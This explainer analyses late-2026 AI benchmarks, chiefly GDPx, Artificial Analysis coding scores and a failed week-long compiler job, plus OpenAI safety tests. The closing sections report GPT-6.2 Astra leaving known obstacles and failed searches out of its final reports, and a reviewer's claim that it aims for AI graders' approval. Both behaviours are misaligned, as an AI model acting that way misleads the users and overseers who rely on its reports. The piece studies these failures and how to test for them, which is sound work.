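GDPx may be more relevant to a chip designer or a trading firm than a broad test of office work would be. Its overall ranking is weak evidence for an estate agent or a city government, because none of its 11 domains covers their work.

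SemiAnalysis offers one piece of evidence that its ranking is sensible. Kan and colleagues were pleasantly surprised that the launch ranking without cybersecurity, biology and alignment matched their own impression of the models. This is mildly reassuring, but they also chose the domains, so the ranking and their impressions are not fully independent. SemiAnalysis later gave little weight to other users' impressions when they disagreed with its ranking.

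### The scores at launch and on November 26

SemiAnalysis tested 20 models for the launch. The table combines the launch scores that Kan and colleagues listed on the site with the scores of new models in the November 26 update:

| Model | Developer | GDPx score | First ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 19.3% | November 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 16.4% | November 26 |
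| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0% | Launch |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9% | Launch |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 10.1% | November 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6% | Launch |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9.0% | Launch |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 8.5% | Launch |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4% | Launch |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2% | Launch |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 7.3% | Launch |
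| Muse Wonder | Meta | 6.8% | Launch |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% | Launch |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 5.1% | Launch |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 3.9% | Launch |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 2.7% | Launch |

Carbon was fifth on November 26 and Neon sixth. Carbon was also the best model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic, so models from those two companies must have held the top four places. Opus 5.5's launch score would put it third or fourth. The other of those two places probably went to GPT-6.2 Sol, since GPT-6 Astra's launch score is below Carbon's.

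Both leading companies roughly doubled their GDPx scores within a month. OpenAI went from 9.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 19.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Fable went from 8.5% to 16.4%. On the Intelligence Index, the same updates added 5 points for Astra and 15 for Fable. The two benchmarks therefore differ on which company made more progress, and also on which model is best.

Results on the Intelligence Index and GDPx differ even more for Google's models. Neon was one point behind Astra on the Intelligence Index but scored only about half as much on GDPx. Kan and colleagues concluded that Google's models were clearly behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's in nearly every domain. Biology was an exception. Neon scored highest there, but they think this is probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refused more of the tasks.

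### How much of the lead comes from alignment

Astra's lead over Fable is 2.9 points. If the overall score is a simple average of the 11 domains, the 28.3-point gap in alignment accounts for about 2.6 points of that lead (28.3 ÷ 11), and the other ten domains combined account for about 0.3 points.

Astra still leads Fable when alignment is removed from the average. Astra's 11 scores average 19.3, so they must add up to 212.3. Without the 37.6 for alignment, the other ten add up to 174.7, compared with 171.1 for Fable.

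| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 domains | 19.3% | 16.4% | 2.9 points |
| Alignment only | 37.6% | 9.3% | 28.3 points |
| Average of the other ten | 17.5% | 17.1% | 0.4 points |

A 0.4-point lead across ten domains equals less than one task out of about 187, so it is effectively a tie.

The result depends somewhat on the weights. If SemiAnalysis instead counted all 206 tasks equally, and each of the 14 partners wrote the same number, Fleet's roughly 15 alignment tasks would add 2.0 points to Astra's lead. Twenty-one alignment tasks would account for the whole lead. Under any of these assumptions, alignment matters more to the result than the other ten domains combined.

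Astra and Fable can have equal averages and still differ by field. SemiAnalysis called Astra bad at software engineering, so Astra may have scored higher than Fable in other fields. Mowshowitz wrote that Astra's gains were concentrated in the science-heavy domains. A laboratory and a software company could therefore reach different conclusions about which model is better.

Alignment explains much less of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra. No earlier model had scored above 9.3% in alignment, so GPT-6 Astra scored between zero and 9.3%. The higher alignment score therefore accounts for between 2.6 and 3.4 points of the total gain of 9.7 points, and other domains account for the rest.

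Astra would also keep its lead over Google without alignment. Carbon's average would then be between 11.1% and 12.0%, depending on its alignment score. Astra's 17.5% is at least 5 points higher.

### What the alignment tasks measure

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, SemiAnalysis attributed much of Astra's gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. SemiAnalysis had left insurance out of GDPx as an industry, but insurance tasks evidently helped Astra rank first.

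To take an invented example, such a task might require an AI agent at an insurance company to handle a claim for a damaged car by arranging the repair. The customer's file also contains a medical report from the accident. A careful agent would send the garage the details of the damage but not the medical report, and would ask an employee before approving a large payment. A less careful agent might arrange the repair just as quickly but forward the whole file and approve the payment itself.

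This kind of care is useful to anyone who gives an agent access to private records or a company's money, but it is only part of what researchers mean by alignment. An agent could protect personal data and still misunderstand what its user wanted, or look for a way to pass a test without doing the work. A test of permission must also account for unnecessary questions, since an agent that asks before every step is safe but not very helpful.

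Mowshowitz doubted the result, writing that "the alignment of alignment metrics leaves much to be desired". In the same review, Astra seemed to him "pretty misaligned", tending to go beyond the task and aim for whatever an AI grader would approve of. If SemiAnalysis uses AI graders for some of these tasks, that tendency could raise Astra's score. Mowshowitz's judgement covers much more behaviour than permission and privacy, so it does not contradict the 37.6%, but it is a good reason not to treat that number as a general measure of whether Astra can be trusted.

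Fable's low score is also hard to interpret. Safety classifiers sometimes stop a model in three domains, including alignment, so some of Fable's failures may have been blocked requests rather than careless behaviour. A hospital choosing between the two models would need to know how many failures were of each kind, because a blocked request delays the work while a leaked record can harm a patient.

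### Safety classifiers and the second leaderboard

The second GDPx leaderboard covers eight domains, leaving out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the domains where safety classifiers sometimes intervene. The November 26 version also gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main leaderboard uses all-or-nothing marking.

The main leaderboard counts a refusal as a failure, which can lower a model's score substantially. Suppose a model could solve 20% of the tasks in both cybersecurity and biology, but its classifier blocks half of the ones it could solve. It would lose 10 points in each domain. With 11 equally weighted domains, its overall score would fall by 1.8 points, nearly two-thirds of the gap between Astra and Fable.

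The launch results suggest effects of this size are realistic. Meta's Muse Wonder Full came fourth on the main leaderboard, half a point ahead of Fable 5.1. Kan and colleagues found Muse Wonder Full to be the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin, and used it as an example of how much classifiers matter when choosing a model. When they left out the three affected domains, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models generally took the top places and Meta's were well behind. Carbon was the only model from another company to come close to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

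Kan and colleagues consider both leaderboards defensible, and the better choice depends on the buyer's work. A model that refuses to examine a vulnerability is no help to a security company, so the refusal should count against the model. A company that does no work in biology or security will rarely trigger the classifiers.

The main leaderboard is therefore the better guide to what customers can get from a model across all 11 domains. The second is more useful for a chip designer or a trading firm. Neither measures how well a model would have done on the blocked tasks. Leaving out a domain also discards the tasks the model attempted in it, including those it solved.

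The second leaderboard drops alignment, cybersecurity and biology to correct for refusals by both models, but this choice of domains is likely to help Fable more. Alignment is one of Astra's strongest known domains, and dropping it alone lowers Astra's average from 19.3% to 17.5%. Dropping all three would raise Astra's average above 19.3% only if it had scored less than about 10% on cybersecurity and biology. Fable's average would rise above its original 16.4% as long as it had scored less than about 20% on those two.

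Kan and colleagues report that OpenAI still came first on the second leaderboard. This agrees with the calculation above, in which Astra stayed slightly ahead without alignment, and is the best evidence that Astra's first place does not depend entirely on that domain. But the second leaderboard also drops two other domains and changes the grading, so it does not isolate the effect of alignment.

The change in grading could affect the ranking considerably. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in law and finance, so those domains had little influence. On the second leaderboard they are two of the eight domains, or a quarter of the total if the domains count equally. A model may move up because SemiAnalysis has removed its refusals, or because it is good at producing nearly correct legal work. The launch version of the second leaderboard dropped the three domains without changing the grading,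 which made the effect of dropping them easier to understand.

Kan and colleagues noticed a change in how OpenAI's models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself now refuses some tasks that the classifiers used to block. A classifier is separate from the model and can stop a request before the model starts work, while the model refuses in its own answer, after reading the request.

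The benchmark counts both kinds of refusal as failures, but the difference can matter to a customer. Software that switches to another model when a classifier blocks a request may not recognise a polite refusal written by Astra. Because Astra itself can also refuse, a buyer cannot judge how much it will refuse from the strength of its classifiers alone.

### How firm the ranking is

With about 19 tasks in each domain, each solved task adds about 5 points to the domain score and about half a point to the overall score. Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable therefore equals about six tasks. In the alignment domain, Astra's 37.6% equals about seven of the 19 tasks, and Fable's 9.3% equals just under two. Carbon leads Neon by fewer than two tasks across the whole benchmark.

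With a different set of equally difficult tasks, Astra's score would typically change by about one standard error:

√(0.193 × 0.807 ÷ 206) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

This treats each task as simply solved or failed. Partial credit and repeated attempts would make the figure smaller. If the two models again share about half of the luck, the standard error of the gap between them is also about 2.7 points. These differences would then look as follows:

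| Comparison | Gap | Approximate number of tasks | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra over Fable 5.2 | 2.9 points | 6 | 1.1 |
| Fable 5.2 over Carbon | 5.5 points | 11 | 2.3 |
| Astra over Carbon | 8.4 points | 17 | 3.3 |

Astra's lead over Fable is small enough that chance in the choice of tasks could easily explain it. Both models' leads over Carbon are much stronger evidence of a real difference. Fable's 3-point lead over Astra on the Intelligence Index was about twice its standard error, calculated by the same method, so the Intelligence Index is stronger evidence for Fable than GDPx is for Astra. Both results could be correct, though, because the two benchmarks test different work.

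Astra's 28-point lead over Fable in alignment is more certain than its overall lead. With only 19 tasks in the domain, the standard errors are large, at about 11 points for Astra and 7 for Fable. Even if the two models' sampling errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 13 points, less than half the gap itself. Astra is therefore probably better at this type of alignment task. But one company wrote all the tasks, and many may test the same few habits. If Fable tends to act without asking, it could fail several tasks for that one reason.

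Most differences between two models in a single domain are less certain than this. A 10-point gap amounts to only about two tasks. A customer interested in one field is better off treating small gaps there as ties and trying both models on some of its own work.

### Cost per task

GDPx also compares the models' scores with their average cost per task. At launch, the tested models cost from around a dollar to tens of dollars per task. On the site, Kan and colleagues placed six models on the Pareto frontier: Opus 5.5, Carbon, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra was not among them. Opus 5.5 was the best choice at the expensive end, and OpenAI's models were the best choices in the middle of the cost range.

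By November 26, OpenAI's models occupied the whole frontier except the cheapest end, where DeepSeek's model kept a place. Fable 5.2 was not on the frontier, and only Astra scored higher, so Astra must have cost no more per task. Opus 5.5 and Carbon had also dropped off, so for each of them, some OpenAI model scored at least as high and cost no more.

Astra's top score on GDPx guarantees it a place on the cost-performance frontier, as Fable's did in the cost comparison by Artificial Analysis. Outside the alignment domain, the two models scored nearly the same on GDPx, but Fable was no cheaper than Astra. For work in the other ten domains, price is therefore a better reason to choose Astra than its first place, unless the buyer's field is one where Astra is weak.

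## Software engineering scores and the compiler test

GPT-6.2 Astra's coding results are weaker than its overall rankings. SemiAnalysis called the model bad at software engineering in the same article that ranked it first on GDPx. On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, Astra scored no higher than its predecessor, although it probably cost less to run. According to a developer's letter that Implicator reported, Astra spent 11 days on a compiler without making it any faster. The compiler result is the most striking of the three but also the least reliable, because it comes from a single project.

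### SemiAnalysis's verdict

Kan and colleagues call Astra "bad at SWE" (software engineering) in the subtitle of their November 26 article. The free part of the article gives no score for this, because the breakdown by domain is in the paid part. "Bad" could mean that Astra scored well below its rivals, or only that it did worse in software engineering than in other fields.

Astra could rank first overall under either meaning. If the 11 domains count equally, a 10-point deficit in software engineering lowers a model's overall score by only 0.9 points. Astra's 28-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 in alignment could offset a 28-point deficit in software engineering.

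The domain also has only about 19 tasks, so a score of 20% has a standard error of about 9 points, and a 10-point gap between two models could easily be chance. A much larger gap would be convincing, but "bad" doesn't show how large the gap was.

All the software engineering tasks come from Datacurve. According to a company profile on AI Engineer, Datacurve sells coding data, practice environments and benchmarks to model developers, and some of its tasks represent hours or days of work. A possible explanation for Astra's result is that Datacurve's tasks happen to suit other companies' models.

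An earlier Datacurve benchmark, DeepSWE, makes this less likely because it evidently did not put OpenAI at a disadvantage. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that when Datacurve released the benchmark in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 70%, 16 points ahead of its nearest competitor.

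OpenAI's later models made little progress on DeepSWE, however. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. The 4-point drop is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance, but the scores show no sign of the improvement GPT-6 Astra made on other tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra did poorly on Datacurve's GDPx tasks, that result may be part of the same pattern.

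Epoch AI found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra by combining many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked the model first overall but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Kan and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also beat GPT-6 Astra in this field, narrowly winning the software engineering domain when GDPx launched. These results make SemiAnalysis's verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra believable even without the score.

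### What the Coding Agent Index measures

For the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis runs OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. For the command-line tasks in the Intelligence Index, it runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that works with any company's model, according to an Artificial Analysis post that The Code reproduced.

Running a model in its developer's own tool does not always raise its score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 59% in the Intelligence Index and 56% in Codex, the developer's tool. The difference is only two of the 66 tasks, so the two harnesses worked about equally well for this model.

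The current version of the index is the average of three tests, as Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains. An agent makes three attempts at each task:

| Test | What the agent does | Tasks | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Changes the code of a real open-source project | 132 | 0 if it fails an essential check, otherwise 70% to 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Completes a job at the command line | 66 | Pass or fail |
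| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Explains how existing code works | 124 | Pass only if the answer meets every requirement |

One third of the score comes from answering questions about code. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that an agent can understand a project well and still be less reliable at changing it, or the reverse. It recommends looking at the three test scores as well as the average.

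Agents have internet access during the FrontierCode tasks, which come from real projects, so the accepted solution to a task may be online. An attempt scores zero if the agent looked it up. On Terminal-Bench, an AI judge reads the full record of every successful attempt to check whether the agent copied an answer or interfered with the grading. Reading a library's documentation is allowed, since programmers routinely do this.

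### Astra's flat score

Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was level with GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index when both ran in Codex at max effort. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on the Intelligence Index.

The index can stay level even when scores on the individual tests change. GPT-6.2 Sol's score on the questions about code fell 14 points, which alone would lower its index score by 4.7 points. Its index score fell only 3 points, so Sol must have gained about 5 points in total on the two tests of practical work. Astra may also have become better at writing code and worse at explaining it.

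Astra could still be 2 or 3 points better than its predecessor at this kind of work and get the same score on the index. The same method as for the Intelligence Index gives standard errors of about 4, 6 and 4 points for the three tests, and about 3 points for their average.

Refusals may also have affected the comparison, because some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws. If a provider's safety filter blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis runs it again, up to 10 times, before giving a zero. If the model itself refuses and ends the attempt, it gets a zero immediately.

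This difference could put GPT-6.2 Astra at a disadvantage, because Kan and colleagues found that the model itself refuses some tasks that its predecessor's classifiers blocked. The same request might therefore have had up to 10 retries with the old model and none with the new one. The effect is limited, since a model blocked on 2% of attempts can lose at most 2 points.

Given these explanations, Astra's ability to write code may have improved or declined somewhat even though its score stayed flat, so the score is not evidence of progress.

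### The position of its rivals

In September, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Coding Agent Index:

| Model | Coding tool | Score in September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 55 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Muse Code | 54 |

These scores are not comparable with November's, because Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with a version of FrontierCode in October and upgraded FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench in November. The new tests are harder. GPT-6 Astra's 62 was the average of 56% on Terminal-Bench, 62% on the questions and 68% on DeepSWE. The same model would average about 53 if its 42% on FrontierCode 2.0 replaced its DeepSWE score.

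Between September and November, Anthropic also replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 with the much stronger Fable 5.2. So the coding ability that earned GPT-6 Astra a tie for first place in September was probably not enough to lead in November.

### The lower cost

Astra's clearest advance in coding is its lower price. GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task on the September index, about 40% less than Fable 5.1 for the same score. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the same tokens would cost at most $5.67 per task, and less if many of them were cached input, which OpenAI made 60% cheaper.

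The November results support this estimate. Artificial Analysis placed several effort levels of both Astra and Sol on the Pareto frontier of coding score against cost per task. A company that was satisfied with GPT-6 Astra's code can expect similar work for less money.

These costs assume that the customer pays per token. Artificial Analysis points out that many developers use Codex or Claude Code through a monthly subscription. For them, the plan's usage limits matter more than the price per token.

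### FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0

FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 make up a quarter of the Intelligence Index. They are a better guide than the Coding Agent Index to whether Astra can do practical programming, because neither requires the agent to explain code.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how maintainers of open-source projects chose the tasks for the benchmark's first version by hand. Some tasks came from a series of related changes to a project and others from informal requests. Many earlier benchmarks automatically collected single changes and turned them into tasks.

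Automatic collection can produce unfair tests. For example, a correct solution might fail because a test requires the exact wording of an error message that wasn't in the instructions. Cognition calculated that FrontierCode misjudges attempts 81% less often than other leading benchmarks. Cognition was assessing its own product, but unfair tests are a real problem, and asking maintainers is a sensible way to reduce them.

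Successful attempts on FrontierCode score between 70% and 100%, depending on how many of the less important checks they meet, so a model's overall score can be lower than the share of tasks it solved. GPT-6 Astra's 42% in October means that between 42% and 60% of its attempts were successful. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 46%, the range is 46% to 66%. Opus may have solved more tasks than Astra, or about the same number with better code.

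Rojas reported that OpenAI's Sol model nearly matches GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. Sol costs a quarter as much per token, so teams that mainly need changes to existing projects have good reason to try it first. Astra's 5-point lead over Sol on the Intelligence Index must come almost entirely from other tests.

In September, GPT-6 Astra led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 59%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 40%. Artificial Analysis listed that lead among the main results in its announcement. Its November summary of GPT-6.2 Astra's strengths includes neither Terminal-Bench 4.0 nor FrontierCode, so the new model probably led neither test.

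A moderate improvement on both tests would explain little of Astra's higher place on the Intelligence Index. A gain of 5 points on each would add 1.25 points to its index score, a quarter of its total gain.

SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis also disagree about how useful Terminal-Bench is. Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis consider version 4.0 saturated, while Artificial Analysis kept the benchmark in both of its indices and only improved the grading. The best score in September was 59%, which left plenty of room for better models. Either the leading models improved very quickly in the following weeks, or SemiAnalysis was using "saturated" loosely.

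### The compiler project

Implicator's example, ts-rust, is a much longer job than those in the benchmarks. It is a rewrite of TypeScript in Rust, a language known for fast programs. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, that lets programmers state what type of data each part of a program uses. Its compiler checks these types and turns the code into ordinary JavaScript. The check can be slow on large projects, so programmers want a fast compiler.

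The developer Theo asked Astra to speed up ts-rust and "also make it smaller". According to Theo's letter, as Implicator reported it, Astra worked for seven days, added no improvements to the project and left the compiler 56% slower. Theo then told Astra to concentrate on speed, and it ran for four more days without changing anything.

The original request had two aims, speed and smaller size, that can conflict. For example, a common way to speed up a program is to copy a short piece of code into every place that uses it, which makes the program larger. "Smaller" could also mean either the finished program or the source code. An agent that prioritized size might slow the compiler down while trying to follow the instruction.

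That excuse doesn't apply to the last four days, when speed was the only aim, and it doesn't explain why Astra left the compiler so much slower. An agent can easily time the compiler before and after each change and undo any that slow it down. A simple test should have revealed a 56% slowdown. The failure looks more like poor checking than a lack of advanced programming knowledge.

However, Astra started the second run after a week of unsuccessful work on the same project, and the earlier changes may have made the compiler harder to improve. An agent can also return to the same ideas when it reads its notes from a failed week. A new session with a new copy of the original code would have been a fairer test.

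Theo also gave figures of under two weeks and about $20,000 for Anthropic's Opus, and over $300,000 for earlier OpenAI models. Given their size, these sums seem to be for the original rewrite of TypeScript in Rust, which is a different task from speeding up the result. In a rewrite, the agent can check the new compiler's output against the existing one's. An agent asked to make the compiler faster has no correct answer to copy and no obvious point at which to stop.

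If the figures are for the rewrite, they suggest that Opus did it for less than a fifteenth of what the earlier OpenAI models cost. They are not evidence that Opus could have made the finished compiler faster, or that the rewrite would have cost as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with its predecessors. The amounts are also Theo's own and may be list prices, which subscribers don't pay.

### How much weight the compiler project deserves

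One failure is weak evidence about how often a model fails. A model that completed two-thirds of such projects would still fail at the rest, and developers are more likely to write a public letter about a spectacular failure than a routine success. It is also unclear how much faster anyone could have made ts-rust. If its developers had already found the easy improvements, an expert might have needed weeks to find another.

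Theo may also have used an unfinished version of the model. The two runs took 11 days, but on November 26 Astra had been publicly available for only nine. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported OpenAI's view that some early reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, and only repeating the test on the released model could show whether it is correct.

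Other early testers had similar trouble, though. Keverenge reported complaints about unproductive loops and about Astra stopping before it finished a task. Four days of work with no changes fits the first complaint. The reports may overlap, since early testers often share their experiences and journalists quote the same people. Adam Holter, for example, co-wrote SemiAnalysis's November 26 article and was among the early testers Implicator quoted.

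The strongest reason to take the project seriously is its length. Even benchmarks that specialise in long coding jobs are much shorter. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a test with 34 tasks, one of which is to rewrite Git, the standard program for tracking code changes, in the programming language Zig. Each task has a limit of 20 hours. Theo's first run lasted 168 hours, more than eight times that limit.

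In a week-long run, a poor decision on the first day can affect everything the agent does later. The agent also has to rely on summaries because it cannot keep all its work in its context. A model that performs well for an hour may therefore do badly over a week, and neither of Artificial Analysis's coding scores would show this.

Proper tests of week-long work would be expensive. FrontierSWE runs each model five times on every task, or 170 runs. At a week each, 170 runs would take more than three years of agent time, although a tester could do many at once. Until someone pays for such a test, buyers have to rely on stories like Theo's or on their own trials.

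Theo's compiler project is a good reason for developers to supervise long jobs more closely, whichever model does them. An automatic rule that rejected any slower version of the compiler would have prevented the 56% slowdown, and checking the results after the first day could have saved much of the remaining time. FrontierSWE includes performance tasks, so Astra's results on it would be a better basis for judging whether the model is bad at performance work.

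### OpenAI's own coding claims

OpenAI advertised Astra and Sol as better at coding, with a "cleaner code style", and said both produce better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

The claim about style could be true even if the Coding Agent Index score stayed flat, because only one of the index's three tests, FrontierCode, could reward cleaner code. If half of a model's FrontierCode attempts were acceptable and tidier code raised their average mark from 80% to 90%, the FrontierCode score would rise by 5 points. The Coding Agent Index would rise by only 1.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

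Cleaner code is still valuable because someone has to read it before adding it to a project and maintain it afterwards. But it would not have helped Theo, who needed a faster compiler.

The evidence for greater efficiency is stronger. Astra and Sol did well on cost in Artificial Analysis's coding tests, and OpenAI's models used fewer output tokens than their rivals at most score levels on the Intelligence Index. Lower prices explain part of Astra's cost savings, but not the lower token use.

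The general claim of better coding has the least independent support. Artificial Analysis found no overall improvement in Astra and a decline in Sol, and SemiAnalysis was critical. However, Artificial Analysis tested at max effort, which is slower and more expensive than the settings most people use. If the new model reasons more efficiently, the improvement could be larger at medium or high effort, where the older model had less time to make up for its mistakes. A team that already uses GPT-6 Astra could check by running the same few tasks on both models at its usual effort setting.

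## Missing facts and unreported obstacles in the model's answers

GPT-6.2 Astra is about twice as likely as GPT-6 Astra to finish a coding task without telling the user about an obstacle it met. OpenAI found this in its own tests, so the result is not independent. News reports sometimes confused it with an Artificial Analysis finding about the cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol became worse at answering questions about a codebase because it left out key facts more often.

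### Blocker Deception

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the two models, includes a test called Blocker Deception. In this test, GPT-6.2 Astra left a known obstacle out of its final report in 22.28% of coding tasks, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra.

The test is about the message that an agent writes at the end of a job. In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to correct the way a program calculates delivery charges, and then to check the new version against a file of last year's orders. An omission could happen like this:

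1. The agent finds the mistake in the program and corrects it.
2. It looks for the file of orders, but the file is missing, so it can't do the check.
3. It ends the job with the message "I corrected the charge for large parcels."

Everything in the message to the developer is true, but it omits that the agent looked for the file and failed to find it. An agent that forgot the check and never looked for the file would have made a different mistake, because it wouldn't have known about the obstacle. To judge a case like this, a grader has to compare the message with the record of the agent's work.

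Some messages are harder to classify, such as "Further testing may be useful", which hints at the problem but leaves out the fact that the file is missing. A strict grader would count this as an omission, but a lenient one might not. The exact rate therefore depends on the grader, though a comparison between two models is more reliable if the same grader marks both.

According to the card's safety overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles. For Sol, this is a comparison with a larger and more expensive model, and it doesn't show whether Sol is worse than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol.

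GPT-6.2 Astra would probably conceal a problem in far fewer than 22.28% of ordinary jobs, because many jobs go smoothly. If an agent met a serious obstacle in one job out of ten and the model behaved as it did in the test, about 2 jobs in 100 would end with an unreported obstacle. With GPT-6 Astra, it would be about 1 in 100. For a company that runs thousands of jobs a week, the difference would be dozens more unreported obstacles each week.

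The increase is too large to be luck. If 11.09% is a simple share of attempts, OpenAI must have graded at least 433 attempts, because no share of a smaller number rounds to 11.09%. With 433 attempts by each model, the standard error of the 11-point gap would be about 2.5 points. Even if the attempts were five near-identical tries at each of 87 tasks, the standard error would be under 6 points, about half the gap.

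Comparisons with earlier OpenAI reports are less reliable. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a test called Coding Deception. By October 7, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed Blocker Deception instead. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests in between, so a September score for GPT-6 Astra may come from a different test.

OpenAI benefits when its models look good, so it has little reason to exaggerate their faults. The increase is therefore easier to believe than a favourable result from the company would be, but OpenAI's explanation of the cause isn't necessarily as reliable.

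### Broken Search Tool

OpenAI groups Blocker Deception with a second test, Broken Search Tool, under the heading "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". In the second test, the obstacle is a search tool that doesn't work. OpenAI reported that the new models more often failed to mention obstacles in two tests, so the problem isn't limited to writing code.

Suppose a user asks for the current import duty on bicycles and tells the model to look it up. The search returns an error, and the model answers "The duty is 14%," using a rate from its training data. To judge the answer, a grader would again need to know whether the model received the error and whether it told the user that the search had failed.

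Even if the 14% is correct, the user would believe that it came from a search made that day, when it might be two years old. The model could instead say "I couldn't search, but the rate was 14% when I last had information", which gives the same number and lets the user decide whether to check it.

An unreported search failure is harder to notice than an unreported coding failure. The developer in the earlier example could discover the missing file by opening the project folder, but an answer from memory can look exactly like an answer from a search. The risk is greater with a model that tends to guess when it doesn't know a fact, and Astra's 59% hallucination rate suggests that Astra does. A search tool reduces guessing only when it works, so users need to know when a search has failed.

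### OpenAI's explanation and the remedy in Codex

OpenAI suggests that the omissions come from training the models to give concise answers. This is plausible, because someone who reads many reports a day will prefer short ones. A model that learns to shorten its reports may drop a sentence about a missing file along with the unnecessary detail.

If so, the saving is too small to justify the omission. A sentence about an obstacle takes roughly 25 tokens, which cost a tenth of a cent at Astra's prices. Most of an agent's output tokens go to reasoning and the work itself, so OpenAI could make the models efficient without shortening what they report about failures.

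Training with AI graders may also cause these omissions. Developers often train models this way, and a grader may give a higher score to a report that sounds complete than to one that admits a gap. Mowshowitz saw a tendency in Astra to aim for an AI grader's approval, and a model with that tendency could learn to leave out bad news even if nobody had asked it to be brief.

The two explanations predict different omissions. If a model leaves things out only for brevity, it should drop good and bad news of similar importance about equally often, whereas a model that has learned to please graders should drop mainly the bad news. A tester could check this by giving an agent jobs with one unexpected success and one unexpected failure, and counting how often the final message mentions each.

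OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding tool, that it says substantially reduce the omissions. The instructions would have to prevent about half of the omissions to bring GPT-6.2 Astra back to the level of GPT-6 Astra. The older model might also improve with the same instructions, so a fair comparison would give them to both.

The instructions worked, which fits the idea that the models can report obstacles but don't treat them as important enough. This is weaker evidence about why they don't, since a model that aims to please a grader would also start reporting obstacles when instructed to.

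The remedy is to change the harness, not the model. A company that uses Astra through the API in its own software doesn't automatically get Codex's instructions and has to write its own. Those instructions could require the agent to list everything it couldn't do or check, and to write "none" if the list is empty. The agent could still leave something out, but its report would then contain a false statement, which is easier to test for than an omission.

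### Whether an omission is deception

Deceiving someone usually means intentionally making them believe something false. The agent in the delivery example made no false statement, and Blocker Deception counts omissions regardless of intent. If training the model to be concise is the whole cause, the developer ends up misinformed even though the model had no goal of misleading them.

One argument for OpenAI's word is that a final report is meant to tell the user how the job stands. A builder who finds a rotten beam while replacing a roof, then sends a bill that lists only "roof replaced", has misled the customer, who reasonably assumes that the builder would have mentioned a serious problem. Users make the same assumption about an agent, and the agent had the information.

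"Omission" is a more accurate word than "deception" for what the 22.28% measures. "Deception" fits better when the message also implies something false, such as "the new version is ready to use" when the model never checked it. Counting these cases separately would help because they call for different remedies. A reminder to mention obstacles may be enough for a model that is too brief, but a model that claims to have done work it did not do needs different training.

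The user has the same problem whichever word is used. The developer may start using the new version to charge customers, believing that the agent tested it against a year of orders. If large parcels to islands now cost ten times too much, the developer will first learn of it from a complaint. By then the developer may have made other changes and will have to work out which one caused the error. If the report had included one more sentence about the missing file, the developer could have found it in a few minutes.

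Omissions also do more damage when one agent works for another. A company might have one agent plan a project and several others carry out its parts. The planning agent reads only their reports, because reading everything would fill its context. If a report leaves out a failed step, the planning agent will plan the next steps as if it had succeeded, and a person may never check the original record.

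### Why benchmarks of finished work miss the problem

Most agent benchmarks grade only the files an agent produces, so its final message has no effect on the score. With binary grading, a failed task gets zero whether or not the agent reports the failure.

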